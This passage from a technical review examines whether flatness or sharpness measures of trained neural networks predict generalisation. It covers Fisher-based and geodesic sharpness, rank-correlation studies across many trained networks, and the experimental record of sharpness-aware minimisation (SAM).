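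They also trained 20 networks with each of four kinds of data augmentation. The gaps here are in accuracy, as fractions.

| Augmentation | Measure (lower is flatter) | Generalisation gap | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 0.265 | 0.58 |
| Cropping and flipping | 4.33 | 0.179 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 0.178 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 0.194 | 0.73 |

Within each group, flatter networks had smaller gaps, but the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest overall and had the largest gap. This may be because a network trained on the same unaltered images every time can make very confident predictions on them, which lowers p(1 − p). Choosing a training recipe by this measure would have selected the worst of the four.

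### Measures built on the Fisher matrix

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) used the Fisher information matrix G to define the Fisher-Rao norm, wᵀGw, which measures the network's size, not curvature. Rescaling does not change it. For the two-weight network with squared error, the norm is 4 at every (a, 1/a).

For a ReLU network without biases we can calculate it exactly. Multiplying all the weights in L layers by 1 + ε multiplies the output by (1 + ε)ᴸ, which implies w·∇f = Lf. Under squared loss, with G computed on the training examples, the norm is therefore

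wᵀGw = L² × mean of f(xᵢ)².

At a perfect fit, f(xᵢ) equals the training label, so all perfect fits with the same number of layers have the same Fisher-Rao norm, whether they have learned the task or memorised the labels. Under cross-entropy, the norm varies among networks that classify every training example correctly, because it depends on their confidence.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed a sharpness measure based on the Fisher matrix that stays the same under changes of variables and under rescaling of ReLU networks. They also used it as a penalty during training. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* continues this line with the trace of G⁻¹H. The full matrices are too large to compute, so its experiments keep only the diagonal entries gᵢ and hᵢ and estimate

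h₁/(g₁ + λ) + h₂/(g₂ + λ) + … + h_N/(g_N + λ), with λ = 10⁻⁶.

The paper acknowledges that this estimate is not exactly invariant. Rescaling a network's layers changed it, though much less than it changed the ordinary trace. The paper attributes this change to its method of estimating the Fisher entries, but the constant λ would be enough to break invariance by itself. In the two-weight network at a = 1,000, λ cuts the first term from 1 to 0.5.

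On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the estimate from 388 to 71,656, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. But the estimate was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, so the trace would have ranked the networks in the same order, and the experiment gives no evidence that invariance helped. The CIFAR-10 experiment varied the learning rate, with one run for each value.

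| Learning rate | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network had the worst accuracy, which the authors attribute to unstable training at the largest step size. Their PAC-Bayes bound is also inconclusive. As printed, it has sharpness in the denominator, so the guarantee improves as sharpness rises, although they state the reverse.

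### Rewritings that are not rescalings

Adding the same number to every output bias of a classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it can change sharpness measured in a weight-scaled box. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. If both output biases are 0, they cannot move within the box. If both are 10, they can each move by 0.5 at ρ = 0.05, and moving them in opposite directions can raise the loss on the example from 0.010 to 0.027. Kwon and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for biases to avoid this. That works for output biases, but a hidden unit's bias grows with its incoming weights when the unit is rescaled, so with a fixed scale, rescaling can again change the measured sharpness.

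The problem is more serious for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* lists four classes of change that leave a transformer's function the same: permutations, semi-permutations, orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) and general invertible maps. Rotations and other invertible maps generally change the relative radius, because they mix weights together.

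For example, let the output be GHᵀ = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂, with a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. Both G = (1, 0) with H = (1, 1) and G = (1, 10) with H = (−9, 1) give an output of 1, and an invertible matrix A turns one pair into the other. At τ = 0.01, the first pair has a relative radius of 0.068. The second has a relative radius of only 0.0037, because its output is the sum of −9 and 10, and small relative changes in the weights change that sum much more. Replacing 10 and −9 with k and 1 − k, for a large enough k, makes the radius as small as we like, just as rescaling did for b.

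Da Silva and colleagues argue that this is why adaptive sharpness works quite well for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 but tends to break down for transformers. Their remedy, geodesic sharpness, is

max L(γ_ξ) − L(w), over every starting velocity ξ with length at most ρ.

Here γ_ξ is the point reached after one unit of time by setting off from w with velocity ξ and travelling as straight as possible. The measure of length must respect the symmetry. For a change Δ in the matrix G, one suitable squared length is

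trace((GᵀG)⁻¹ΔᵀΔ),

as long as GᵀG has an inverse. When G becomes GA⁻¹, the change Δ becomes ΔA⁻¹, and the A's cancel. The velocity must also have no part that points along the symmetry, since moving that way would not change the function.

If lengths are measured relative to each weight, the straightest path in the two-weight network multiplies each weight by a growing factor eˢ. Adaptive sharpness instead multiplies each weight by 1 + s, the first two terms of the series for eˢ. The two measures are nearly the same at small radii. With ρ = 0.1, the highest output reached from 1 is 1.152 for geodesic sharpness and 1.146 for adaptive sharpness. They differ a lot at large radii, and with ρ = 1 the outputs are 4.11 and 2.91. For attention layers, da Silva and colleagues approximate the path by adding the next term of the series.

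Paper Digest, a site that summarises research papers, gives the researchers' results as Kendall rank correlations. For 72 vision transformers that the researchers fine-tuned on ImageNet, two versions of geodesic sharpness had correlations of −0.71 and −0.70, against −0.41 for adaptive sharpness. The negative sign means that sharper models generalised better, which the researchers had not expected. For 35 BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.38, against about 0 for adaptive sharpness. Geodesic sharpness, which respects more of the symmetry, had the stronger correlation in both cases, but with opposite signs. Someone choosing between two new models could use the measure only if they knew the sign in advance.

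### Why invariance is not evidence of prediction

Invariance to rescaling only guarantees that rescaled versions of a network, which compute the same function, get the same score. A measure that gave every network the same score would also be invariant, but it could not predict which networks generalise better.

Less trivial measures can fail too. One such measure is the smallest trace over all rescaled copies of a network, which rescaling does not change. In the ±1 task of Wen and colleagues, with biases in the hidden layer, this smallest trace is the same for the network that has learned the rule and the one that has memorised the training examples.

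A proof that flat solutions generalise therefore needs something besides invariance. Miyagawa, who treats all equivalent weight settings as one point, proves for perfect fits under squared loss that

mean of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (Λ²C²/r²) × flatness,

where ∇ₓf is the slope of the output with respect to the input and r is the length of the shortest training input. The constant Λ is the size of the first layer's weight matrix, and C compares slopes in the weights with slopes in the reduced space. The flatness on the right is invariant, but Λ depends on which of the equivalent weight settings we choose to represent the function. The inequality bounds how quickly the output changes around the training examples. To extend this to test data, Miyagawa assumes that new inputs lie close to training inputs and that the function is well behaved between them. These are assumptions about the data and the learned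 function, much like the condition on labels in the bound for relative flatness.

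## Across many trained networks, does measured flatness track test performance?

Among small image networks trained from scratch with the same data augmentation, flatter ones usually have smaller generalisation gaps. The relation weakens or reverses when the networks being compared use different kinds of augmentation, include transformers, or start from pretrained weights. In recent work, measuring flatness by the rise in loss some distance from the solution predicted the gap much better than measuring it by curvature at the solution.

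### Kendall rank correlation

The Kendall rank correlation compares two orderings of the same networks, one by sharpness and one by generalisation gap or test error. It goes through every pair of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the sharper network has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. If there are no ties,

correlation = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in the wrong order).

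A positive correlation means that flatter networks tend to generalise better. At a correlation of 1, sharpness orders every pair of networks correctly. It gets a quarter of the pairs wrong at 0.5, half at 0, and 70% at −0.4.

The correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap depends heavily on which networks are compared. Suppose three networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 11 and 12 points. Three more, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 3, 4 and 5 points. Within each group, sharper networks have larger gaps. When the groups are combined, the 6 pairs within groups are in the right order but the 9 pairs across groups are in the wrong order, so the Kendall rank correlation is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Taleghani and colleagues found much the same pattern in networks trained with four kinds of augmentation.

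Pooling networks trained with different hyperparameters can also make a poor measure look good. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the example of a measure that ranks networks accurately when the learning rate varies but no better than chance when the batch size does. Such a measure can still have a high correlation over the pooled set.

Studies also differ in what they try to predict. Some predict the gap between training and test error, which is almost the same as the test error once training error is near zero. Others predict the gap between training and test loss. This also depends on how confident the network is when it is wrong, so two networks that make the same mistakes can have very different test losses.

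### From one setting to seven

Keskar and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch versions of six networks. The large-batch versions were sharper and did worse on test data. But only batch size differed within each comparison, so it could have changed both sharpness and test accuracy without either affecting the other.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to reduce this problem by varying many settings at once. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each of seven settings, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01 and dropped the few that never got there. Without a common stopping point, some networks would fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would predict much of the generalisation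 gap. With repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested more than 40 measures.

A second score, the granulated Kendall coefficient, deals with pooling. It groups networks that differ in only one setting, computes the Kendall correlation within each group, and averages over the groups and then over the seven settings. A measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 on the ordinary correlation but 0.11 on the granulated one.

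The study's best sharpness measure is close to the inverse of a flat radius. It is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the most damaging direction. It scored 0.484 on the ordinary correlation, meaning about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.516 on the granulated one. A version that ignores the sizes of the weights scored 0.399 and 0.406, and one that uses random noise instead of the worst direction scored 0.365 and 0.315. On SVHN the best measure scored 0.568 and 0.517.

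The table shows the average correlation with the gap when only one setting varies. The last column comes from ranking the networks by a rule of thumb about the setting, such as "more dropout means a smaller gap", without measuring the network.

| Setting varied | Inverse radius, scaled by weight size | Inverse radius, unscaled | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.532 | 0.652 |
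| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.326 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.296 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.592 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.171 |

The scaled radius did well for the learning rate, depth and weight decay, but it barely reflected the effect of dropout, which reliably reduced the gap. For most settings, the rule of thumb did about as well as the measurement, or better.

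Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise, to show how hard the task is. The ordinary correlation for this ranking was 0.438 with 5 percentage points of noise and 0.714 with 2 points. Over the whole set, the best sharpness measure was about as informative as the true gap with 5 points of noise.

Another of their tests scores, from 0 to 1, how much information a measure's ordering of two networks gives about the ordering of their gaps when up to two of the settings are already known. The scaled radius scored 0.054. Only one other measure scored higher, at 0.056, and it ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. The true gap with 2 points of noise added scored 0.164. Most of the information sharpness gave about the gap was therefore already available from the settings.

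Jiang and colleagues used small convolutional networks and left out data augmentation because many augmented networks could not reach the target loss. Later studies found that augmentation is among the settings that disrupt the correlation most.

### Average score or worst score?

An average can hide a setting in which a measure fails. In the table, the unscaled radius averages 0.406, but it ranks networks in the wrong direction when dropout varies. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover, so researchers should judge a measure by its worst result.

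"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) tested how well 24 measures predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. It used thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. For each kind of change in these settings, it counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction for the change in the gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments in total. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one kind of change, so judged by its worst result, no measure did better than a coin flip.

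The results varied by setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effect of width or depth, although some measures based on PAC-Bayes theory were right in a large share of cases. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed.

This test is harsh because a measure that fails once can get the same worst score as one that fails often. Dziugaite and colleagues use it to find failures and then study them. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the same kind of test to networks trained on medical images. PAC-Bayes flatness measures that account for weight size had the best overall correlation, and flatness measures were among the most robust. However, many of the measures tested failed completely for at least one pair of groups.

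Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. A support vector machine picks the smallest weights that separate the two classes with a margin of at least 1. The size of those weights depends on how close the classes are, so it tracks test error across datasets. But doubling the weights after training changes none of the classifier's decisions. The size of the weights results from the data and the training rule and predicts test error only while that rule stays the same, and the same could be true of flatness.

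### Transformers and pretrained networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks, and set up the comparison to favour it. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, because changing either alters the loss surface. They measured every network on the same unaugmented training images.

They tested two versions of the flat-minimum hypothesis. In the strong version, sharpness correlates closely with generalisation across the whole set of networks. In the weak version, the flattest networks generalise well, but some sharp ones may too. The theorem of Vardhan and colleagues resembles the weak version because it covers only solutions that are nearly as flat as possible.

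The main measure, a form of adaptive sharpness, is the largest rise in loss on sets of 256 training examples when each weight can move by a small fraction of its size (0.2% in the image experiments). Like relative flatness, adaptive sharpness falls as a network becomes more confident, even if its decisions stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore computed each value twice, once on the raw scores and once after dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation across the classes.

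The first comparison covered 56 vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image. All were trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training), and their test errors ran from 21.8% to 37.2%. Low sharpness did not predict low test error with either version of the measure. With normalised scores, sharpness split the networks into those trained with dropout or stochastic depth and those trained without, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. With raw scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. Some networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet were at least as sharp as those trained from scratch, but generalised much better.

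The second set contained 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. One was the original, and the other 71 had been trained further on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, numbers of epochs, weight decay and augmentation. Sharpness did not indicate which networks had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet test images.

Flatness consistently correlated with more mistakes on images from other sources, which test how a network copes with a shift in the data. These images were artistic renditions, sketches, and a set of unusually difficult photographs. This contradicts the common expectation that flat minima are especially robust to such shifts.

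The third set consisted of 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seed. They did almost equally well on the standard test, which left little variation for sharpness to predict. They differed greatly on HANS, a test for reliance on shortcuts such as shared words, and on one part of it their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any of the tests.

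The ImageNet networks had not reached zero training error, so the slope of the loss could have affected the worst-case measurements. Adaptive sharpness also changes under some rewritings of an attention layer that leave its output the same. Da Silva and colleagues corrected for this attention-layer problem and found stronger correlations, but the correlation was still negative for image models.

To deal with the slope, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10, where they trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. The networks differed in learning rate and in their use of augmentation, mixup (training on blends of two images) and SAM.

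Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup, flatter networks had clearly lower test error, but over the whole set of ResNets the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the scores were normalised. This is the same effect as in the six-network example above. The transformers did not show a strong positive correlation even within the groups, and with raw scores their correlation was −0.68. Some pairs of transformers had the same test error although one was ten times as sharp as the other.

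They repeated the analysis with 12 definitions of sharpness and several radii and reached similar conclusions. Neither the strong nor the weak version of the hypothesis held. A theorem for the weak version could still be true of solutions that are nearly the flattest possible, because the flattest of 200 trained networks may be far from that limit.

### The role of the learning rate

Sharpness consistently fell as the learning rate rose, for both the ResNets and the transformers, and most clearly among networks trained with the same augmentation. Theory predicts this for ordinary curvature, because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the curvature is high. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it also holds for adaptive sharpness.

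If sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, it will predict generalisation wherever the learning rate does. For a ResNet trained from scratch, a high learning rate usually improves test accuracy, so flatter networks do better. For a pretrained network, a high learning rate changes more of the features learned from the much larger first dataset. Those features help on unfamiliar images, so flatter networks do worse on them. The correlation between flatness and test accuracy changes sign, although a higher learning rate gives a flatter network in both cases.

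The same argument weakens the earlier positive results. A high learning rate helps largely because it makes SGD noisier, and batch size, momentum and weight decay affect that noise too. In a study that varies all four, a single trend may therefore appear several times. The results of Jiang and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Sharpness scored well for learning rate and weight decay, fairly well for batch size, and poorly for dropout and width, but its high score for depth does not fit.

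Differences in learning rate cannot fully explain the correlation between flatness and test performance. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the initial weights of small image networks, loss under noise still correlated with validation loss. But the correlation was close to zero across the 50 fine-tuned BERT models, which also differed only in their random seed.

A small model shows that the best measure can also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness at a perfect fit equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. If one solution has coefficients 3, 0 and 0 and another has 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the first is flatter by average-case sharpness (3 against 4.5) and the second is flatter by worst-case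 sharpness (1.5 against 3). The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all inputs matter about equally. When they trained 200 such networks on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, even average-case sharpness, the better measure for that task, had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

### Sharpness together with complexity

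Neyshabur and colleagues had argued from PAC-Bayes theory that sharpness must be combined with another quantity, such as the size of the weights, to explain generalisation. Jiang and colleagues tested formulas that combine the two and found that leaving out the size of the weights made almost no difference to how well the formulas tracked test performance.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formulas were at fault, so they compared networks on sharpness and complexity separately. The theory predicts that if one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it will have the smaller gap. If it is flatter but more complex, the theory makes no prediction, so they skipped the pair. Their contradiction rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the flatter and simpler network has the larger gap.

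| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |

Of the six pairs in this invented example, B and C are not comparable, because B is flatter and C is simpler. Among the other five, only the pair A and C contradicts the theory, so the rate is 20%. Ranking by sharpness alone covers all six pairs and is wrong on two, or 33%.

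They trained networks in twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum within each. They kept only the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 networks per combination and 455 in all.

The study used four measures of complexity, including the weight norm and the function norm. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, which rescaling can change. The function norm is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of reference images, after subtracting each image's mean score over the classes. It depends only on the network's outputs, so changing the weights in a way that preserves those outputs doesn't affect it.

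Sharpness can be measured as curvature at the solution or as the rise in loss at a distance, when random noise is added to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. Both versions scale with the weights. In ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, the trace at the solution paired with the weight norm gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Measuring the trace at the larger distance cut this to 3.4%.

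The next table shows the percentage of wrong orderings for eight of the twelve combinations. The first three columns of figures each use one measure, and the last pairs sharpness at a distance with the function norm.

| Network | Trace at the solution | Trace at a distance | Function norm | Trace at a distance with function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
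| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 21.2 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 17.2 | 12.8 |

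Curvature at the solution was usually worse than guessing at predicting which of two networks would perform better on test data. For the vision transformer, it ranked 84.8% of pairs wrongly, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of −0.70, close to the −0.68 that Andriushchenko and colleagues found for their vision transformer. Sharpness measured at a distance from the solution, used alone, did much better in most comparisons.

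Some of the improvement in the last column is automatic, because two measures that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. If each gets 20% of pairs wrong, independently of the other, only 6% of the pairs on which they agree are wrong. Cheng and colleagues often found a larger improvement than independent errors would produce. For ResNet-18 without normalisation, sharpness at a distance misorders 19.1% of pairs and the weight norm misorders 36.4%. If these errors were independent, about 12% of the pairs on which the two agree would be misordered. The actual figure is 3.4%, so the two measures tend to be wrong about different pairs.

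The measures clearly fail for the WideResNet without normalisation. Pairing sharpness at a distance with the function norm gave a contradiction rate of 31.3%, slightly worse than the function norm alone, and no other pair had a rate much below 28%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this calls for better measures or a third factor. Measuring sharpness at the larger distance instead of at the solution does not always help, either. For the vision transformer without normalisation, it raised the contradiction rate with the weight norm from 24.5% to 39.5%.

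The function norm remained reliable when networks were pooled across architectures, optimisers or datasets. Paired with the trace at a distance, it gave contradiction rates of 2.1% to 6.6% in four pooled sets, compared with 9.2% to 30.7% for the weight norm.

These are the strongest results so far in favour of measured flatness, but they do not address the finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that mixing different kinds of augmentation broke the correlation for ResNets. Cheng and colleagues did not mix kinds of augmentation, and the four settings they varied within each combination mostly change the noise in SGD. They also tried several distances and used the largest in their main results. The rates were often lowest at that distance, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

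### Why a finite distance may say more than curvature

The advantage of measuring flatness over a finite distance probably comes partly from confidence, which lowers the curvature at the solution. Suppose two two-class networks make the same decisions, but one gives a training example a score of 5 for the correct class and the other gives it a score of 10. If the score is proportional to a single weight, the more confident network is 37 times flatter, as measured by curvature scaled by the weight's size.

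If a large change in the weights pushes both scores to the wrong side, to −2.5 and −5, the losses become 2.6 and 5.0, and the more confident network is sharper. It also has the higher test loss, because its loss is about twice as large on any test image that both get wrong. Sharpness at a distance therefore ranks the two networks correctly by the gap in loss, while curvature at the solution ranks them in the wrong order. This would explain why curvature often did worse than chance among networks whose training loss was almost zero.

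The two networks make exactly the same mistakes, so their test errors are equal. Because Cheng and colleagues predicted the gap in loss, some of their success, especially with the function norm, may come from predicting overconfidence rather than accuracy.

The evidence from Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem. Their radius depends on training error, which does not change when all the network's output scores are multiplied by the same positive factor, and they predicted the gap between training and test error. But their results include no measure of curvature at the solution, so they cannot show that measuring over a finite distance was what helped.

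The other possible reason is that curvature at a solution may not predict the loss some distance away. The flat radius b can reflect that more distant loss, but only if its tolerance is large enough. If the tolerance is tiny, b depends only on the slope and curvature at the solution. The measure of Jiang and colleagues uses a tolerance of 10% training error, so it reflects how far the low-error region extends.

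### Newer studies that disagree

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) bases its sharpness measure on Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a quantity is spread, indexed by a number α. It reports a strong Kendall correlation between this measure and the gap between training and test loss, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on several other tasks, higher than for the other sharpness measures it tested. The paper varies α and reports the value with the highest correlation. Kwon and colleagues chose their radius for adaptive sharpness in the same way. A fair test would choose α on one set of networks and measure the correlation on another.

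Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about measures taken from trained weights. They changed one training setting at a time for a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and found that the path norm, another measure of complexity, could vary by several orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. Switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate reversed the direction in which the path norm changed late in training. Their main experiments do not test sharpness by itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about flatness.

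Their closest test of flatness uses a PAC-Bayes measure that divides the size of the weights by the amount of random noise the network tolerates. Training settings affected this measure much less than they affected the path norm. But its values were nearly the same for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely and fell at different rates as the training set grew. A measure like this could rank networks trained on one dataset without reflecting that one dataset is harder than another.

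Whether this is a failure depends on what flatness is supposed to explain. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately excluded comparisons across datasets, because different training data produce different loss surfaces. Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the trace at a distance with the function norm still gave contradiction rates of about 3%.

In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the measure that did track both the difficulty of the dataset and the fall in error with more data estimates the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. This probability is the quantity behind the volume argument. The estimate treats the network as a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model that ignores how training shapes a network's internal features. Because it does not use the trained weights, it gives the same value for SGD and Adam,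 so it cannot be used to predict which of two networks trained on the same data will do better.

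## Does training a network to be flatter make it test better?

Training a network to be flatter often improves its test performance, but flatness does not explain the improvement well. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) flattens networks and usually improves image classifiers, but most of its benefit depends on a detail that has little to do with the flatness of the full training loss. Several other changes to training flatten a network without improving its test performance. Training networks to be sharp harms test accuracy, but the penalty used in the main experiment of this kind changes more than sharpness.

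### How SAM works

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of them, which Foret and colleagues approximate with two gradient calculations per step:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at that point.
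4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from the uphill point.

The exact gradient of the worst-case loss has another term because the uphill point moves when w changes. Foret and colleagues drop this term, and keeping it gave worse results in an initial experiment. The ball usually worked best among the neighbourhood shapes their definition allows.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁x) shows how these steps lead to a flatter solution. The network fits its one training example wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and the trace of the Hessian is 4.25 at (2, ½) and 2 at (1, 1). Suppose the weights are at (2, ½), a tiny distance above the valley floor, with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Plain gradient descent barely moves, because the slope is almost zero. SAM rescales the tiny gradient to length 0.1 and adds it to the weights, which gives the point (2.024, 0.597), where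 the slope is steep. A step using that slope overshoots the valley floor and ends at (1.988, 0.458). The next step uses the slope at an uphill point on the other side of the valley and ends at (1.998, 0.515).

The two crossings nearly cancel, but they leave a small drift along the valley, which reduces w₁² − w₂² from 3.75 to 3.73. On this loss, every SAM step shrinks this difference, which is zero at the flattest solution, (1, 1). *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes the same motion more generally, as bouncing across a ravine while drifting towards a smaller top eigenvalue of the Hessian. It does not establish how the width of a minimum relates to performance on new data.

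### How much SAM helps

Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training on CIFAR up to twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and reported its best result. The table gives test errors in per cent. The ImageNet figures are the best over runs of 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, basic augmentation | 18.8 | 16.5 |
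| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

The gain from SAM is largest for networks with little other protection against overfitting. Adding ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs layers during training, and AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation, shrinks the gain for PyramidNet from 5.1 points to 0.3. On ImageNet, part of the gain comes from the extra computation. A ResNet-50 trained with SAM for 100 epochs had an error of 22.5%, slightly worse than ordinary training for 200 epochs, which takes about as much computation. In the same comparison, the larger ResNet-152 had a lower error with SAM (19.2%) than with ordinary training (20.3%).

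Foret and colleagues saw the most striking gains from SAM when they corrupted the training labels. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, SAM reached 77.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 26.2% for ordinary training.

SAM also finds flatter minima, as it was designed to. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the top Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. But SAM could lower both sharpness and test error without one causing the other.

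Results for language models are less clear. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) reported that SAM improves generalisation in these models. In the pretraining experiments of Watts and colleagues, however, SAM's advantage on benchmarks appeared only after fine-tuning. SAM's extra gradient calculation also requires a lot of computation for large models, and variants such as *Momentum-SAM* (2024) aim to avoid it.

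### Why small groups of examples matter

The theory behind SAM concerns the nearby weights with the highest loss on the whole training set. In practice, SAM looks for such weights separately for each small group of m examples, and Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups generally gave better test accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100: with no weight perturbation, with random perturbations, with the worst perturbation for the whole training set, and with the worst perturbation for each group of 128 examples. The perturbation sizes spanned four orders of magnitude. Only the last method substantially improved test error.

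This is a problem for the usual justification of SAM. The PAC-Bayes bound behind it applies to the average rise in loss under random noise. Replacing that average with the worst rise only loosens the bound, and finding a separate worst point for each group, the only method that helped much, loosens it further.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two simple explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first was that a single uphill step finds the worst point more accurately for a small group than for a large one. But taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error, and on CIFAR-10 it mainly halved the best value of ρ. The second was that small groups change the effect of batch normalisation, which depends on the examples it averages over. But the benefit remained with group normalisation in its place, which does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

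SAM may work by lowering the sharpness of the loss on small groups of examples rather than the sharpness of the full loss. To check, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured worst-case sharpness on groups of 128 examples for networks with zero training error.

| Training method | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 1,024 | 7.14% | 29.53% |
| SAM, batches of 1,024 | 6.80% | 28.31% |
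| SGD, batches of 128 | 6.17% | 25.06% |
| SAM, batches of 128 | 5.16% | 23.61% |

At each batch size, the SAM network was flatter than the SGD network and had lower test error. But the large-batch SAM network was flatter than the small-batch SGD network and had higher test error on both datasets. Flatness did not correctly rank all four networks by test error at any perturbation radius.

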